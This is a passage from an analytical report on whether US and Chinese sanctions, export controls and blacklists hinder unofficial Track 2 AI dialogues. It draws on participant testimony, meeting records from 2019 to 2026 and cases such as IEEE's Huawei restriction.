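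The October ban on cooperation probably still applies, although Beijing lifted or paused many measures from 10 November 2025, after the trade truce. Reuters' *China rolls back, suspends retaliatory measures against some US entities* (2025) reports that these included unreliable entity listings from March and April. China also suspended measures announced on 9 October, the day of the 14 listings, but the official statement quoted by the law firm Pillsbury refers to export controls. Two trade-measure trackers, Global Trade Alert's *China* (2025) and Digital Policy Alert's *China* (2025), record the October listings as in force. When Beijing renewed its suspension in November 2026, for only two months, the renewal covered the 11 entities from April 2025.

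Suspension would not have restored normal dealings anyway. Xinhua says Chinese companies may apply to do business with the 11 entities, and officials will approve eligible applications. Beijing's June 2026 measures matter less to meetings because the limits described in Arnold & Porter's *China Imposes Export Control and Government Procurement Restrictions on Designated U.S. Companies* do not cover conversation.

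### Visas and research money

Visa decisions are separate from Entity List entries, so an organiser can comply with every export rule and still lose a speaker to a visa refusal. The NCUSCR teams raised visa refusals in their 2025 consensus text. Brookings and CISS largely avoid this problem by meeting in third countries, which costs more and does not help a scholar who hoped to visit an American laboratory.

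Research funding is another source of pressure. In July 2026 the Pentagon expanded its list of "problematic" foreign institutions to 130, 88 of them in China, according to *China fordert Ende der US-Sanktionen gegen chinesische Forschungseinrichtungen* (Ren, 2026), an article on a Chinese state news site. The additions included Fudan and Shanghai Jiao Tong universities. The Pentagon said it wanted to stop unauthorised transfers of sensitive technology. Zhou Mi, a researcher at a Chinese commerce ministry think tank, predicted that listed universities would find it harder to keep long-term American partners.

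China's commerce ministry complained that the list obstructs exchange between scientists, but it did not identify any ban on meeting them. The list is more likely to affect exchange indirectly. For example, an American university that depends on Pentagon grants may prefer not to co-host a workshop with Fudan, even if a Fudan professor is welcome at a workshop hosted by someone else.

### Caution that goes beyond the rules

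The Huawei case shows how quickly an organisation can restrict more than the law requires. After the Commerce Department listed the company in May 2019, IEEE stopped Huawei employees from reviewing papers for its journals. TechNode's *Science publisher IEEE raises ban on Huawei employees after protest* (2019) reports that ten Chinese academic societies, including the Chinese Association for Artificial Intelligence, condemned the decision. The China Computer Federation said it would suspend all contact. IEEE then asked the department what the rule meant and had let the reviewers back in by early June, according to *IEEE Reverses Restrictions on Huawei Peer Review Participation* (Tang, 2019).

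Huawei was still on the list when IEEE lifted its restriction on the company's employees. IEEE had learned that the exclusion for published information covered peer review. In a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *IEEE Lifts Restriction on Huawei Employees*, IEEE said it had taken its stricter approach only to protect its volunteers and members. Violations can bring large fines or prison. The revised statement still gave no guidance on private discussions with employees of listed bodies, and told members to ask their own lawyers.

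Companies that write technical standards stayed nervous for longer. Many standards groups included Huawei, and American members did not know whether they could discuss even low-level technology there. A rule in June 2020 did not settle this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Levels Playing Field to Support U.S. Stakeholder Participation in International Standards* (2022) acknowledged that the uncertainty had "undermined U.S. participation and leadership" in standards work. The Commerce Department then allowed Americans to release some low-level technology to listed bodies without a licence if they intended to publish the resulting standard. A 2024 rule exempted certain releases of this kind from the regulations altogether, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department BIS issues new rule to help safeguard US role*.

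This is good evidence that a listing can drive people away from meetings that the government wants them to attend, because it comes from the department responsible for the list, which had little reason to exaggerate the damage. Unofficial AI talks may be more vulnerable in one respect because, unlike standards groups, a small dialogue has no large companies to lobby for an exemption. But most Track 2 guests discuss policy and have fewer technical secrets to worry about.

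A Track 2 group that drafts testing practices for publication, as the CNAS group did, resembles a standards group. A lawyer would need to determine whether it qualifies for the same treatment, and the answer could differ between the main session and a chat over dinner. According to Wiley's alert, BIS warns that one-on-one technical exchanges with a listed company's representative, outside standards work, will probably require a licence.

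The regulations don't show how often organisers respond by leaving a listed institute off the guest list. IEEE's mistake became public because it had issued a written policy and societies protested. A think tank that quietly invites somebody else leaves no such record, and a university lawyer's advice not to attend is normally confidential.

### Choosing an agenda

A legal meeting can still do harm. In *Topics for track IIs*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), Guest and Williams (2024) looked for subjects that Chinese and American experts could discuss without damaging national security. One danger they considered is "proliferation", which means spreading knowledge of how to build AI systems with stronger offensive or dual-use abilities. The other is "unintended capabilities disclosure", which means revealing, against a government's wishes, how advanced its country's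 AI systems already are.

Even discussions of safety can lead to proliferation. Training a model on human feedback, for example, makes it easier to control but also more useful, including to a military. Guest and Williams therefore prefer technical subjects that add little to a model's power, such as keeping several AI systems safe when they interact, or detecting when a system behaves abnormally. They consider governance subjects safer still, such as comparing national regulations, discussing when a developer should bring in outside auditors, or working out what would count as crossing a red line.

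Disclosure is harder to prevent, because participants can reveal information through their choice of subject. If Americans keep returning to AI-designed biological weapons, their counterparts may conclude, rightly or wrongly, that an unreleased American model has become good at designing them. News that a company has started testing for a particular danger can have the same effect. A rival could use such knowledge to find weak points, or might act more boldly once it knew what it faced. According to the brief, it is less certain that disclosure would speed up an AI race, because formal models give conflicting results.

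The brief advises building agendas around published research and avoiding details such as how a company protects its model weights, the numbers that encode what a model has learned. Guest and Williams acknowledge that discussions of accidents would often be more productive if participants could describe what they had seen in unreleased systems. The brief does not cover espionage against people who attend, and it takes no position on whether export controls belong on the agenda.

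These dangers only partly overlap with the legal risks. An American who hints that an unreleased model can write dangerous computer code may reveal a great deal, but the hint probably doesn't count as "technology" because it doesn't explain how to build the model. Explaining an unpublished method for detecting abnormal behaviour to a BAAI researcher could require a licence, even though Guest and Williams rate the subject as low-risk. Legal and security reviews are therefore poor substitutes for each other. Organisers can reduce both risks by asking participants to publish their technical papers before the meeting and discuss only those, but this rules out the unpublished accident reports that might be most useful.

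## What participants say about sanctions, tension and trust

Because the rules leave most policy discussion lawful, much of the evidence of harm has to come from participants, who might report that a colleague could no longer attend or that a session went badly after a new blacklist. Several participants have described their meetings publicly since 2024, and they often mention low trust. The plainest statement that sanctions themselves make unofficial talks harder is a single sentence from Xiao Qian of CISS.

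### Xiao's remark in January 2025

Five members of the Brookings and CISS teams discussed their work at the public Brookings webinar on 10 January 2025. Xiao, who had attended the dialogue since its first meeting, was asked what the group had learned. She said that the general state of relations affected the talks, and that sometimes "the more sanctions coming out, then it is more difficult" to hold them. She added that the teams kept working anyway. No other speaker mentioned sanctions or export controls.

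Her remark is the most direct testimony for the claim because it is about the Track 2 series itself, but it is vague. "Difficult" could mean that Chinese experts struggled to get permission, that people stayed away, or that the discussions got worse. She named no particular sanction or meeting. She had just been talking about relations in general, so she may have meant sanctions as an example of bad relations rather than a separate cause. New sanctions tend to coincide with angry speeches and cancelled official visits, and even a participant would struggle to separate their effects.

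Earlier in the webinar, she said that declining trust and fierce technological competition had made it less certain that the two countries could establish confidence-building measures, which are practical steps to reassure a rival and prevent accidents. She said tension had also limited the group's progress, but she believed the group had achieved its original aims of opening a channel and building understanding among the experts. Xiao and Zhu had made the same point about confidence-building measures in 2024, when they also blamed "intensifying military confrontation" but did not mention sanctions.

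Dong Ting, a CISS fellow who joined the group's work on terminology in September 2023, suggested that bad relations can change the agenda. She recalled a time when substantive dialogue between the two countries had become increasingly difficult. The experts could still usefully discuss terms, because comparing what each team meant by "meaningful human control" showed where their views of risk differed.

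The group may have turned to a glossary as a safer subject because each team distrusted the other's bigger proposals. But it had noticed early on that it lacked shared definitions, so it may have wanted a glossary anyway. The subject wasn't easy, either. By April 2024 the teams had agreed on 25 terms but still disagreed about how to distinguish autonomy from intelligence in a weapon.

### Building trust inside the group

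Chris Meserole, who helped found the series, said at the webinar that it began in a period of "very low trust" and very limited communication, which was one of the reasons for starting it. Low trust is therefore not enough to prevent unofficial talks, although a further decline might slow them.

Meserole said the group built trust among its members by working privately for years before publishing anything. The organisers left time for dinners and side conversations, and friendships formed before the pandemic helped when meetings moved to video. The teams also exchanged memos before the early rounds, and Meserole thought those on how AI systems fail were among the most useful. They showed that the experts on both sides understood the dangers. If each side believes the other doesn't, both have a reason to rush and skimp on safety.

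Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution wrote war games for the group. She made sure that nobody could tell which imaginary country was China and which was the United States. At in-person meetings, Chinese and Americans played on the same team. The group put nuclear weapons into its first scenarios without knowing whether participants were ready to discuss them, and they were. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese cybersecurity scholar who took part, remembered that nobody wanted events to get out of control and almost everyone wanted humans to supervise the AI.

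These methods work best when the same people keep returning, so losing a few long-standing members might do more damage than postponing a round. Kahl called the teams consistent, but Xiao said that CISS draws on a pool of more than 20 experts, who may not attend every time. This lets CISS replace anyone who drops out, but it also means that an outsider would probably not notice if one expert stopped coming after the US government blacklisted their employer.

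The webinar showed how guarded participants can be in public. When a journalist asked how the two militaries' approaches to AI were similar or different, nobody answered at first. "Crickets," said Schneider, who then explained that the United States had published policies on military AI and that the group was still waiting for similar public statements from China. None of the Chinese panellists responded. They spoke much more freely about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches or surpasses human thinking. Lu doubted that current methods would produce it, while Xiao described a fierce debate among Chinese scientists. The silence is weak evidence of what happens in the private sessions, which exist so that people can discuss subjects they avoid in public.

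### What American participants blame

On the Brookings podcast of 1 July 2026, host Ryan Hass asked R. David Edelman, a former US official now at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, what obstacles he and Xiao had described at a recent United Nations conference in Geneva. Edelman talked about distrust between the governments and the strained relationship around the talks. He didn't mention sanctions, export controls or blacklists.

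He may have left sanctions out because they rarely affect him. US sanctions lists include the employers of some potential Chinese guests, while most of the American organisations on China's lists are defence companies. As a former official, he might also prefer not to criticise US policy on a podcast, or he may think sanctions matter less than distrust.

Hass, who has taken part throughout the series, called its progress over seven years "jagged". Some meetings seemed to achieve nothing, and then the dialogue suddenly became more productive. He expected official talks to follow the same pattern and to advance when both countries recognised a shared danger. If sanctions were the main influence, the unproductive meetings should have come soon after new restrictions. Hass did not say which meetings were unproductive, so his account doesn't show whether this happened.

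The two Americans who told DefenseScoop about the Thailand meeting in May 2024 described other difficulties. Jack Shanahan, the retired general, who joined that series around 2020, said that for a while the Chinese and American experts were "talking past each other" about lethal autonomous weapons, and that they understood their differences only after both sides had written down their definitions. Even simple words caused trouble, since the Americans' "system" might be translated as "platform". The unnamed former official remembered a Chinese preference for broad principles and arguments over acceptable error rates.

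Distrust between the governments was one of the group's subjects. In the simulated accident, neither country would have believed the other's explanation for a pilot's death. The official also doubted that either government would let the other lead an investigation into its weapons. The group therefore worked on standards for how a military should investigate its own accidents, so that a rival could trust it to find the cause and keep the weapon out of service until it was fixed. The talks could make progress on these standards even if the governments continued to distrust each other.

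The official's relaxed attitude to spies makes more sense for someone delivering a message than for an engineer with commercial secrets. Shanahan, now an adjunct senior fellow at CNAS, was still discussing such meetings publicly in March 2026, according to CNAS's *An Inside Look at Track 2 AI Meetings* (2026).

Americans in a more commercial series of talks have mentioned restrictions publicly. After meeting in Beijing in October 2025, the NCUSCR teams agreed on a joint text that lists new Entity List additions and higher tariffs among the year's developments. These would have been hard to leave out, since trade policy is part of that group's subject. A security group can discuss nuclear command or weapons testing for two days without mentioning chips, which may partly explain why its American members say so little about sanctions.

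### What Xiao asked for in September 2026

Xiao returned to the subject on 3 September 2026, when the two governments were preparing to restart official AI talks. Relations over AI had worsened during the summer. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had floated sanctions on Chinese AI companies during a dispute over distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. China's commerce ministry had condemned the idea of sanctions. Xiao feared that a cycle of retaliation would undermine the talks before they began.

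She advised against new sanctions or technology restrictions "immediately preceding a dialogue". In the same sentence, she asked for less talk of rivalry and continued room for technical exchange. She was discussing what would help official talks make meaningful progress, and she did not say that unofficial talks would stop without such restraint. She objected to the timing of new measures but did not ask Washington to lift existing ones.

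A few lines earlier, Xiao had written that experts were already discussing many of the technical questions in IDAIS and "a growing number of Track II Dialogues". She saw the main obstacles as political. Her article contains the clearest call for governments to hold back sanctions, but she also reports that unofficial talks were multiplying in a year when, by her account, Washington was expanding its restrictions.

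In a separate passage on scientists, Xiao wrote that opportunities for Chinese and American researchers to meet directly had become "increasingly limited", and that they needed safe places to talk, either online or in third countries. She also raised the concern that taking part could harm researchers' reputations, their employers or their future travel. She did not attribute this concern to sanctions. Visa refusals, security investigations or disapproval at home could also cause it, and some of these would come from Beijing.

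The two statements about scientists are compatible with the growth in dialogues, because a few well-connected people can attend more and more meetings while ordinary researchers lose contact. Taken together, Xiao's remarks make several different claims:

| Statement | Talks concerned | Cause | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Zhu, April 2024 | Brookings and CISS, Track 2 | Strategic differences and falling trust | Halting progress |
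| Xiao at the Brookings webinar, January 2025 | Brookings and CISS, Track 2 | Poor relations and, sometimes, more sanctions | Talks become harder but continue |
| Xiao, September 2026, on governments | Official, Track 1 | New restrictions just before a meeting, among other things | Less chance of meaningful progress |
| Xiao, September 2026, on researchers | Technical exchanges | Not stated | Fewer chances to meet directly |

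Only the January 2025 remark says that sanctions make Track 2 harder. Combining the two September passages to claim that sanctions are frightening researchers away from unofficial talks would go further than Xiao did, although the claim could still be true.

Her article complained about Washington, but she also criticised Beijing for failing to say publicly what it wanted from the official talks, which let Americans set much of the agenda. Her other 2026 essays gave more attention to distrust than to sanctions. In *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, Xiao (2026) called safety one of the few areas where meaningful cooperation was still possible, and her March essay treated the lack of trust as structural.

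Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported on 26 September that the Chinese and US governments had agreed to hold an AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and to set up a channel for AI incidents.

Singer, who convenes Track 2 talks, is less concerned about timing. "There will never be a good time for U.S.-China AI diplomacy," he wrote in May 2026, though he thought 2026 was a much better time than 2024. Xiao would presumably agree that waiting for trust is hopeless, but she believes what governments do in the weeks before a meeting can make it go better or worse.

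### Chinese views around the Beijing summit

Other Chinese experts said little about sanctions when Donald Trump visited Xi Jinping in May 2026. A newsletter, *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, summarised several of their articles. Sun Chenghao, also of CISS, wanted other nuclear powers to join the China-US agreement on human control of nuclear weapons, and wanted detailed rules for applying it. He thought a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems was unrealistic. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading foreign policy think tank in Beijing, argued that only China and the United States could lead the world towards an effective system for governing AI.

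Cai Cuihong of Fudan University came closest to complaining about restrictions. She warned against using AI security as "an all-purpose justification" for treating civilian AI, openly released models and contact between scientists as security threats. She also said China would refuse to be fitted into review systems that Washington had designed alone. She still proposed that the two countries exchange model-testing methods and accident reports. In the newsletter's summaries, none of these experts made lifting sanctions a condition for talks.

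The timing helps to explain the Chinese scholars' optimism. *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had called AI safety a shared challenge just before the summit, and the two presidents then agreed to resume official talks. The scholars therefore had good reason to sound constructive that week. Similar articles written while Beijing was retaliating against new controls would better show whether sanctions change what they are willing to say.

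Later that month, Xiao hosted a CISS podcast about the renewed dialogue. The introduction included the question of what Track 2 could do amid "expanding controls" and insufficient trust. One guest was Fu Hongyu of the Alibaba Research Institute, part of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, and one segment covered how companies could bring first-hand experience to unofficial talks. So at least one person from a major Chinese company was willing to be publicly associated with such talks. But appearing on a Chinese podcast carried little risk after Xi had endorsed the official dialogue, and we can't infer from it whether an Alibaba engineer would go to a closed meeting with Americans.

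Kelly, Beall and Elmgren (2026), who work for American policy organisations, describe in *Ahead of Beijing* their unofficial trip to China about two weeks before the summit to discuss the danger of losing control of AI. They made what they called the American case to their Chinese counterparts. Like the Chinese articles, their trip came at a favourable moment.

### Who is missing

Most of the people cited here run, attend or pay for talks that still exist. Andrew Forrest, whose foundation supports the Brookings series, gave the opening remarks at the 2025 webinar. If a smaller group had collapsed after a new round of sanctions, its organisers would have had no reason to attend. Camp and Bachman found little public information about most of the eight dialogues they counted, so some could have ended without outsiders noticing. The experts who could say most about sanctions may be those who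 declined an invitation because a university lawyer or a ministry told them to.

The people who do speak also have reasons to exaggerate or play down the damage. Xiao works at a Chinese state university, and blaming American restrictions fits Beijing's position. Kahl served in the Biden administration when it imposed the main chip controls, so he is unlikely to blame them. Organisers on both sides need money and official attention, so they have reason to stress how well their meetings survive bad relations, and perhaps to blame outside pressure when the results disappoint.

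Testimony is most believable when it doesn't help the speaker. Xiao admitted at an event opened by her funder that progress had been limited. Hass, who leads Brookings' China centre, said some meetings seemed to make no progress. Xiao also acknowledged that unofficial dialogues were growing, even as she asked for restraint on sanctions. These statements are good evidence that talks can continue through a hostile period while producing less than their members hoped. They are much weaker evidence that sanctions, rather than the wider hostility, limited the results, because only Xiao blamed sanctions and she gave no example.

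### Whether unofficial talks achieve anything

Some people doubt that the talks achieve much, in which case it would matter little if sanctions slowed them down. Hass told Edelman that he had met this scepticism both in government and since leaving it, and Shanahan told DefenseScoop that he completely understood the pessimists.

Doubts about the value of unofficial talks are reasonable. Participants cannot commit their governments to anything, and Chinese scholars have limited freedom to depart from official policy. The Brookings and CISS teams first met in October 2019 but did not publish their glossary until August 2024. Several unofficial dialogues were running after the official meeting in Geneva in 2024, yet the governments took two years to agree to resume official talks.

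Edelman says officials are too busy for "100-hour dialogues, 50-page studies" and rely on outsiders to explore ideas that they can later use or ignore. He compared Track 2 to a United Nations expert group on cybersecurity in which he had taken part, whose conclusions governments were also free to reject. He claims only that private experts may supply better ideas, not that they have more access than diplomats. Xiao defended the slow progress on the glossary, saying at the webinar that the five recognised nuclear powers had needed ten years of difficult discussions to produce their own joint glossary of nuclear terms in 2022.

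Edelman explains why officials might find the talks useful, but it is harder to show that they have. The anonymous participant in the Thailand meeting said, with "some degree of confidence", that AI would probably not have been among the seven results of the Biden-Xi summit in November 2023 without Track 2. By this account, officials on both sides first had to feel comfortable recommending such a complicated subject to their leaders. That is plausible, but Dong Ting recalled that AI was already a buzzword in international security by September 2023, so the presidents might well have discussed it without Track 2.

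It is even less clear what deserves credit for the 2024 agreement on human control of nuclear weapons. Kahl took pride in it, Forrest traced it to the group's glossary, which had appeared only three months earlier, and the newsletter on Chinese experts' views credited the official meeting in Geneva. None of them named an official who had changed position because of the talks.

A more modest defence of unofficial talks is that governments are not ready for ambitious agreements, so somebody has to do the preparatory work. At a Brookings event in October 2026, reported by China Daily, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said "the short answer is no" when asked whether arms control was the right framework for AI at this stage. The two countries see the risks differently and lack the data needed for such negotiations, so he suggested working on standards and guidelines first. Private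 experts can do some of that work without waiting for a treaty. The 22 testing practices that CNAS published in 2024 are an example, though sceptics would be convinced only if a military changed its testing because of them.

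## The record of meetings from 2019 to 2026 set against new restrictions

If new sanctions make talks harder to hold, as Xiao said in January 2025, the Brookings and CISS teams might have met less often after the biggest sanctions. CISS usually publishes a notice after each round of talks, so most of the dates are known.

In early October 2019, the US Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organisations, including the AI companies SenseTime and Megvii, on the Entity List over the repression of Uyghurs in Xinjiang. The hosts had agreed that summer to start a dialogue, and they held the first round in Beijing on 23 October, two weeks after the listing. *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) counts 14 rounds by June 2026.

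The table shows these rounds alongside the largest restrictions up to the end of 2025. It leaves out many smaller listings, so a dash does not mean that nothing happened.

| Round | Date | Place or format | Main restrictions since the previous round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 October 2019 | Beijing | 28 Entity List additions (October 2019) |
| 2 | 14 February 2020 | Munich, with some Chinese scholars on video | – |
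| 3 | 26–27 October 2020 | Online | – |
| 4 | 20 April 2021 | Online | – |
| 5 | 30 October 2021 | Online | – |
| 6 | 7 April 2022 | Online | – |
| 7 | Between April 2022 and August 2023 | Unknown | First broad chip controls (7 October 2022), before or after this round |
| 8 | 29 September 2023 | Milan | US order limiting investment in Chinese AI (August 2023) |
| 9 | 18 February 2024 | Munich | Tighter chip controls (17 October 2023) |
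| 10 | 16–17 June 2024 | Bali | – |
| 11 | 7 October 2024 | Venice | – |
| 12 | 13–14 February 2025 | Munich | More chip controls and 140 Entity List additions (December 2024); Zhipu listed (January 2025) |
| 13 | 15–16 November 2025 | Dubai | BAAI listed (March); tariffs above 100 per cent on both sides (April); US rule on affiliates (September); Chinese rare-earth controls and 14 listings (October); truce measures (from 10 November) |
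| 14 | 11–12 February 2026 | Munich | – |

CISS later dated the third round to 31 October 2020, but CISS (2020) had already reported on 30 October that the round was over, so the earlier dates are almost certainly right. The seventh round is harder to date. CISS said in August 2023 that seven rounds had taken place, and that the seventh had set up a working group on terminology.

### How often the teams met

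When Kahl counted 11 rounds on 10 January 2025, the series had run for about 63 months, an average of one round every 5.7 months. The teams met three more times in the next 17 months, again one round every 5.7 months. The intervals between meetings were also similar, averaging 6 months for the ten up to Venice and 5.4 months for the three after it.

So the series did not slow overall, even though the second period included the worst of the 2025 trade war. This is good evidence, at least for this series, against the claim that sanctions end talks. But there were two slow stretches, and delays like these may not show up in an average.

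Almost 18 months passed between the sixth and eighth rounds, so at least one of the gaps before and after the seventh lasted about nine months. Xiao and Zhu said that the teams kept up two dialogues a year even when relations were at their lowest, but the teams held only three across 2022 and 2023. The other slow period was the nine months between the Munich and Dubai meetings in 2025.

Relations were bad in both periods. The first included the chip controls of October 2022 and the balloon incident. During the second, the two governments raised tariffs until trade was barely possible and threatened each other's supply chains. Amanda Hsiao of the consultancy Eurasia Group calls this "multiple rounds of chicken" in the National Committee on American Foreign Policy's *U.S.-China Next Generation Working Group* (2026). The Dubai talks began five days after the truce measures took effect.

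Both delays have other plausible explanations. China kept its pandemic quarantine for travellers until January 2023, and John Allen, the American co-chair, resigned as president of Brookings in June 2022 for reasons unrelated to China. In 2025 a new administration had just taken office in Washington. The hosts also probably started planning a two-day meeting for more than 30 people in Dubai before Trump and Xi agreed on the truce on 30 October.

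The missing date of the seventh round matters because the October 2022 controls, probably the most important of the period, fall in the same gap. If the teams met before the controls, they then waited almost a year to meet again in Milan. It seems more likely that they met within ten months after the controls, because the terminology group first met in August 2023 and would hardly have waited a year to start.

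The time between other restrictions and the next meeting varies widely. The teams met four months after the October 2023 controls, ten weeks after the December 2024 controls, almost eight months after the BAAI listing, and within six weeks of Beijing's October 2025 listings.

The four online rounds also complicate the count, because video calls need no visa or travel permission and are easier to keep going than meetings in places like Bali. After February 2020 the teams may not have met in person again until Milan, and then they met in person seven times in 29 months. Face-to-face contact therefore increased while chip controls tightened, but the main reason was surely the end of the pandemic.

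### Who came

Attendance grew. CISS reported more than 20 participants in October 2021 and more than 30 in April 2022. CISS's *U.S.-China Track II Dialogue Round XII* (2025) reports nearly 40 in Munich, and CISS (2026) reports more than 40 at the latest round. These totals combine both teams, so they could hide a change in the balance between the two sides.

Zhu Qichao of China's National University of Defense Technology was the Chinese project lead in 2021 and 2022, and CISS (2023) reported that he helped to close the Milan round. His university had been on the US Entity List since 2015, so the listing plainly did not keep him away, although a Chinese military university may care less about an American blacklist than a company with American customers does.

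CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) names 17 members of the Chinese team. One is a professor at Beijing Institute of Technology, which Washington put on the Entity List in December 2020, and two are retired senior colonels. Zhu Qichao is not named, but he may not have left the team, since CISS added that a few important members preferred not to be identified. Military rules or fear of criticism at home could explain that preference as easily as fear of American sanctions.

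None of the 17 has a listed affiliation with an AI company, whereas the American team included Michael Sellitto, then head of geopolitics and security at Anthropic. According to CISS (2024), he and Lu Chuanying, a scholar at a Shanghai think tank, opened a session in Bali on the prospects of AI companies in the two countries. Unlike Sellitto, who could describe his own company's position, Lu had to speak about Chinese companies as an academic.

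This is what we would expect if Chinese engineers feared for their careers or their employers. But the list covers only one year, and CISS may have preferred academics from the start. Without an earlier list that included company staff, we can't say that sanctions drove them out.

### Other series

The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (NCUSCR) also continued its digital economy talks, which concern trade restrictions much more directly. The sixth round was in Suzhou in December 2023. According to NCUSCR's *Consensus Agreement* (2025), the seventh opened in Washington on 7 October 2024. The Brookings and CISS teams met in Venice the same day. The eighth ran in Beijing from 28 to 31 October 2025, less than three weeks after China banned cooperation with 14 foreign organisations. NCUSCR's separate series on strategic security also reached its fifteenth round in October 2025.

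In Suzhou the NCUSCR participants had agreed on an unusually direct statement about sanctions. According to NCUSCR's Chinese text, weakening trust had led both governments to put national security first, and American restrictive laws and sanctions orders had forced China to become technologically self-reliant in more and more fields. The participants were describing damage to the two economies and did not claim that their own meetings had suffered.

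Participants looked for less contentious AI subjects. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2024) recommends cooperation in areas where national security matters least and the public benefit is high, such as healthcare, farming and climate. The participants conceded that the pandemic had shown even these areas could become politically sensitive. Semiconductors still remained on the agenda from 2023 to 2025.

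IDAIS scientists met in England in October 2023, Beijing in March 2024, Venice in September 2024, Shanghai in July 2025 and London in 2026. The Shanghai meeting came four months after Washington listed BAAI, the local partner for the Beijing meeting. The series continued and returned to China despite the listing, but the ten-month gap before the Shanghai meeting was longer than the two earlier gaps.

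Several less prominent dialogues met during or soon after the trade war:

| Date | Chinese organiser | Partner | Format |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2025 | Chinese People's Institute of Foreign Affairs | American experts | Online |
| 3 April 2025 | CISS | Carnegie Endowment | Online |
| 16–17 December 2025 | Grandview Institute | Inter Mediate, a British mediation organisation | Beijing |

The first of these was the third in its series. Tencent News' *The Third Meeting of the China-U.S. AI Track Two Dialogue Held* reports that the Chinese delegation included the former ambassador Cui Tiankai and private-sector members, so some Chinese businesspeople were still willing to take part. The December meeting covered AI's effect on nuclear security, among other subjects, according to CUSEF (2025), the Hong Kong foundation that supported it.

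The April meeting is the most informative because it fell within the long gap in the Brookings series. CISS (2025) reported that its experts discussed AI with Carnegie's by video on 3 April, the day after Trump announced tariffs on most of the world, so Beijing had evidently not forbidden CISS to talk to Americans. If Beijing had caused the gap by withdrawing permission, several Chinese institutions would probably have cancelled meetings at about the same time, but the Carnegie, IDAIS and NCUSCR meetings all went ahead between April and October.

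CISS's dialogue with Europe offers a rough comparison. *The Fourth Round of the China-Europe Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (CISS, 2025) dates that round to 12 February 2025, and CISS announced the fifth about a year later. Its teams thus met Europeans twice in the time they met Americans three times. Europe has imposed far fewer restrictions on Chinese AI, so a gap of nine months or more between meetings may have nothing to do with sanctions.

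There is no documented case of a sanction ending any of these series. However, a small series that published its last notice in early 2025 might have collapsed or continued in private, or its organizers might still be trying to schedule the next meeting.

### Agendas, glossaries and joint papers

The Brookings and CISS agenda has changed since the early rounds. In October 2021 the experts compared definitions of military terms and worked through five hypothetical crises involving autonomous weapons. CISS (2022) reported similar discussions the following April, along with a session on how to test AI systems before a military uses them. In Venice they turned to catastrophic risks from advanced AI and to disinformation, according to CISS (2024). The two latest rounds focused on loss of control and on misuse by terrorists and other non-state groups.

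AI had changed by 2025, and loss of control was a more urgent subject than in 2021. This may explain why the talks moved from questions about each other's weapons to dangers that everyone wants to avoid, though a sceptic could call the move a retreat. The teams also still discussed the most sensitive military subject, the connection between AI and nuclear weapons. CISS's *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue* (2025) lists it among the subjects in Dubai, and the teams returned to it in Munich.

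The glossary is a better measure of how much the two teams could agree on. CISS proposed 64 terms and Brookings 42, and 25 of them overlapped. CISS (2023) reported that in September 2023 the working group planned to publish a joint glossary, but in August 2024 the two teams published separate glossaries.

The Chinese glossary, CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024), begins with basic terms. It defines weapons as instruments and devices for attack or defence, used directly to kill enemy forces, destroy facilities or protect against attack. An American reader can compare this definition with the Pentagon's usage and see where the two sides might later disagree. Forrest called the result a "common glossary" at the webinar, but Brookings's term, "parallel glossaries", is more accurate because neither team had to accept the other's wording.

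Two glossaries fell short of the single one planned, but they suited the side-by-side method that Brookings had described in April 2024. The teams used this method again for AI risks in February 2025. CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025) records that they proposed 20 terms and that each side then defined nine of them.

Joint authorship is more demanding for participants because they must put their names to the same argument. Fu Ying and John Allen did this at the end of 2020 in *Together, The U.S. And China Can Reduce The Risks From AI*, which called for common norms despite worsening relations. Members of both delegations later co-wrote Brookings' *Steps Toward AI Governance in the Military Domain*.

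Most of the publications appeared in 2024 or later, after the main chip controls, so sanctions did not stop the teams from writing. The increase in publications doesn't show that relations within the group were improving, because the teams had always planned to work privately for the first few years.

### Human control of nuclear weapons

The most important result participants claim is the principle of human control over nuclear weapons, which Biden and Xi endorsed in Lima on 16 November 2024. Seven months earlier, Brookings had published the teams' "common understanding" on the same point.

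This order of events is the best evidence for giving Track 2 some credit. The teams had written down the principle before the leaders endorsed it, and they had ways to pass it on to officials. American officials could also have learned from the Brookings text that well-connected Chinese experts, including retired officers, were comfortable with the wording.

However, Washington had already made the same commitment in 2022, so only Beijing's half of the agreement needs explaining. Beijing had several reasons to agree in 2024, including American pressure, the official talks in Geneva and the wish for a successful last summit with Biden. Agreeing was also easy, because the principle included no inspections and neither leader had shown any desire to let a machine start a nuclear war.

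In the collection by Xiao and colleagues, Sun Chenghao of CISS describes the 2024 Geneva meeting and Lima agreement without crediting Track 2 for either. He calls unofficial dialogue an "important supplementary channel", although as a member of the project team he had good reason to claim more for its work. He also says that verification problems and a lack of strategic trust still hinder talks on nuclear matters.

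Unofficial talks probably helped prepare the wording and show that it was acceptable. A stronger claim would require a Chinese official's account of why Beijing agreed, or an internal memo that used the teams' work. The Lima agreement also influenced the unofficial talks, since the experts in Dubai took it as the starting point for their own discussion.

### Geneva and the two years after it

The only official AI meeting of these years took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to it in California. They reached that agreement in November 2023, four weeks after the United States had tightened its chip controls. In January 2024, the Chinese foreign minister, Wang Yi, and the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, met in Bangkok and settled on a first session (Sun and Liu 2024, *Getting Along in the Complex World of AI*).

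Expectations for the meeting were low. SecurityWeek described it beforehand as an opening exchange of views, and Xinhua said it would cover technological risks and global governance. *More Voices Would Help AI Dialogue* (Xu and Sun, 2024) reports that the two sides agreed to discuss their concerns and explain how they handled AI risks at home, especially those from advanced systems.

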